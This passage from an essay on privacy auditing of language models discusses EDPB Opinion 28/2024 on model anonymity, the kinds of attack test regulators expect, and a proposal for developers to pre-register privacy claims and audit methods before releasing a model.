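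European regulators put more weight on attacks. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) considers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would take the model itself outside data protection law. It tells national authorities to check for sufficient evidence that nobody can extract personal data about people in the training set by reasonable means, and that the model's answers do not relate to those people. A 2025 presentation by the EDPB secretariat lists attacks that developers should test, including membership inference, reconstruction and regurgitation (reproducing training text). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), the tests should cover widely known, state-of-the-art attacks, and differential privacy is one of the training methods that can support a claim of anonymity.

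The Opinion therefore calls for evidence of both kinds, but it sets no maximum ε or attack success rate. It also does not settle what makes a test sufficient. Google tested for regurgitation with a million prompts, while Diwan and colleagues used frequent passages, and a developer who reported only the first kind of test could show a rate of zero. An authority could avoid this problem by asking how the developer chose the passages and how often each one occurs in the training data.

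### Registering tests in advance

Dreben proposes that developers sign a document before releasing a model. The document would state the formal privacy claim, the details needed to check it, and the attack tests the developer accepts as evidence. For each test, it would specify the threat model, the number of queries, the decision threshold and, where one exists, the statistical method for converting the result to a bound on ε. An outside auditor who ran a test would publish a second signed document linked to the first. Dreben compares this to clinical trials, in which researchers must name their outcome measures before they see the data.

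Registration would help with the statistical problem of choosing the best threshold or attack after seeing the results. It would also clarify disputes like the one over VaultGemma. If Google had registered a test on frequent passages, it could not have dismissed the 7.6% result as irrelevant to its claims about memorisation. Dreben separates memorisation tests, which can only provide evidence of leakage, from audits that give a lower bound on ε.

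However, a developer could register only a weak test, such as one on random samples, and then pass it. Auditors also need to be free to use attacks devised after the developer signed the document, and a result from such an attack may be more important than any registered one. The proposal would work better if outside auditors helped choose the tests and each entry included the highest ε that the test could certify.

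Dreben's sample output for an audit, "lower bound ε̂ ≥ 1.4 ± 0.2", also needs a clearer format. A lower bound should already allow for sampling error, so with the added "± 0.2" a reader can't tell whether the certified value is 1.4 or 1.2.

The main obstacle to reporting both numbers for models such as VaultGemma is that the developer has to plan the audit before training. Dreben notes that the established audits for language models require the tester to insert canaries before training, and that methods for auditing a finished model are still being researched.
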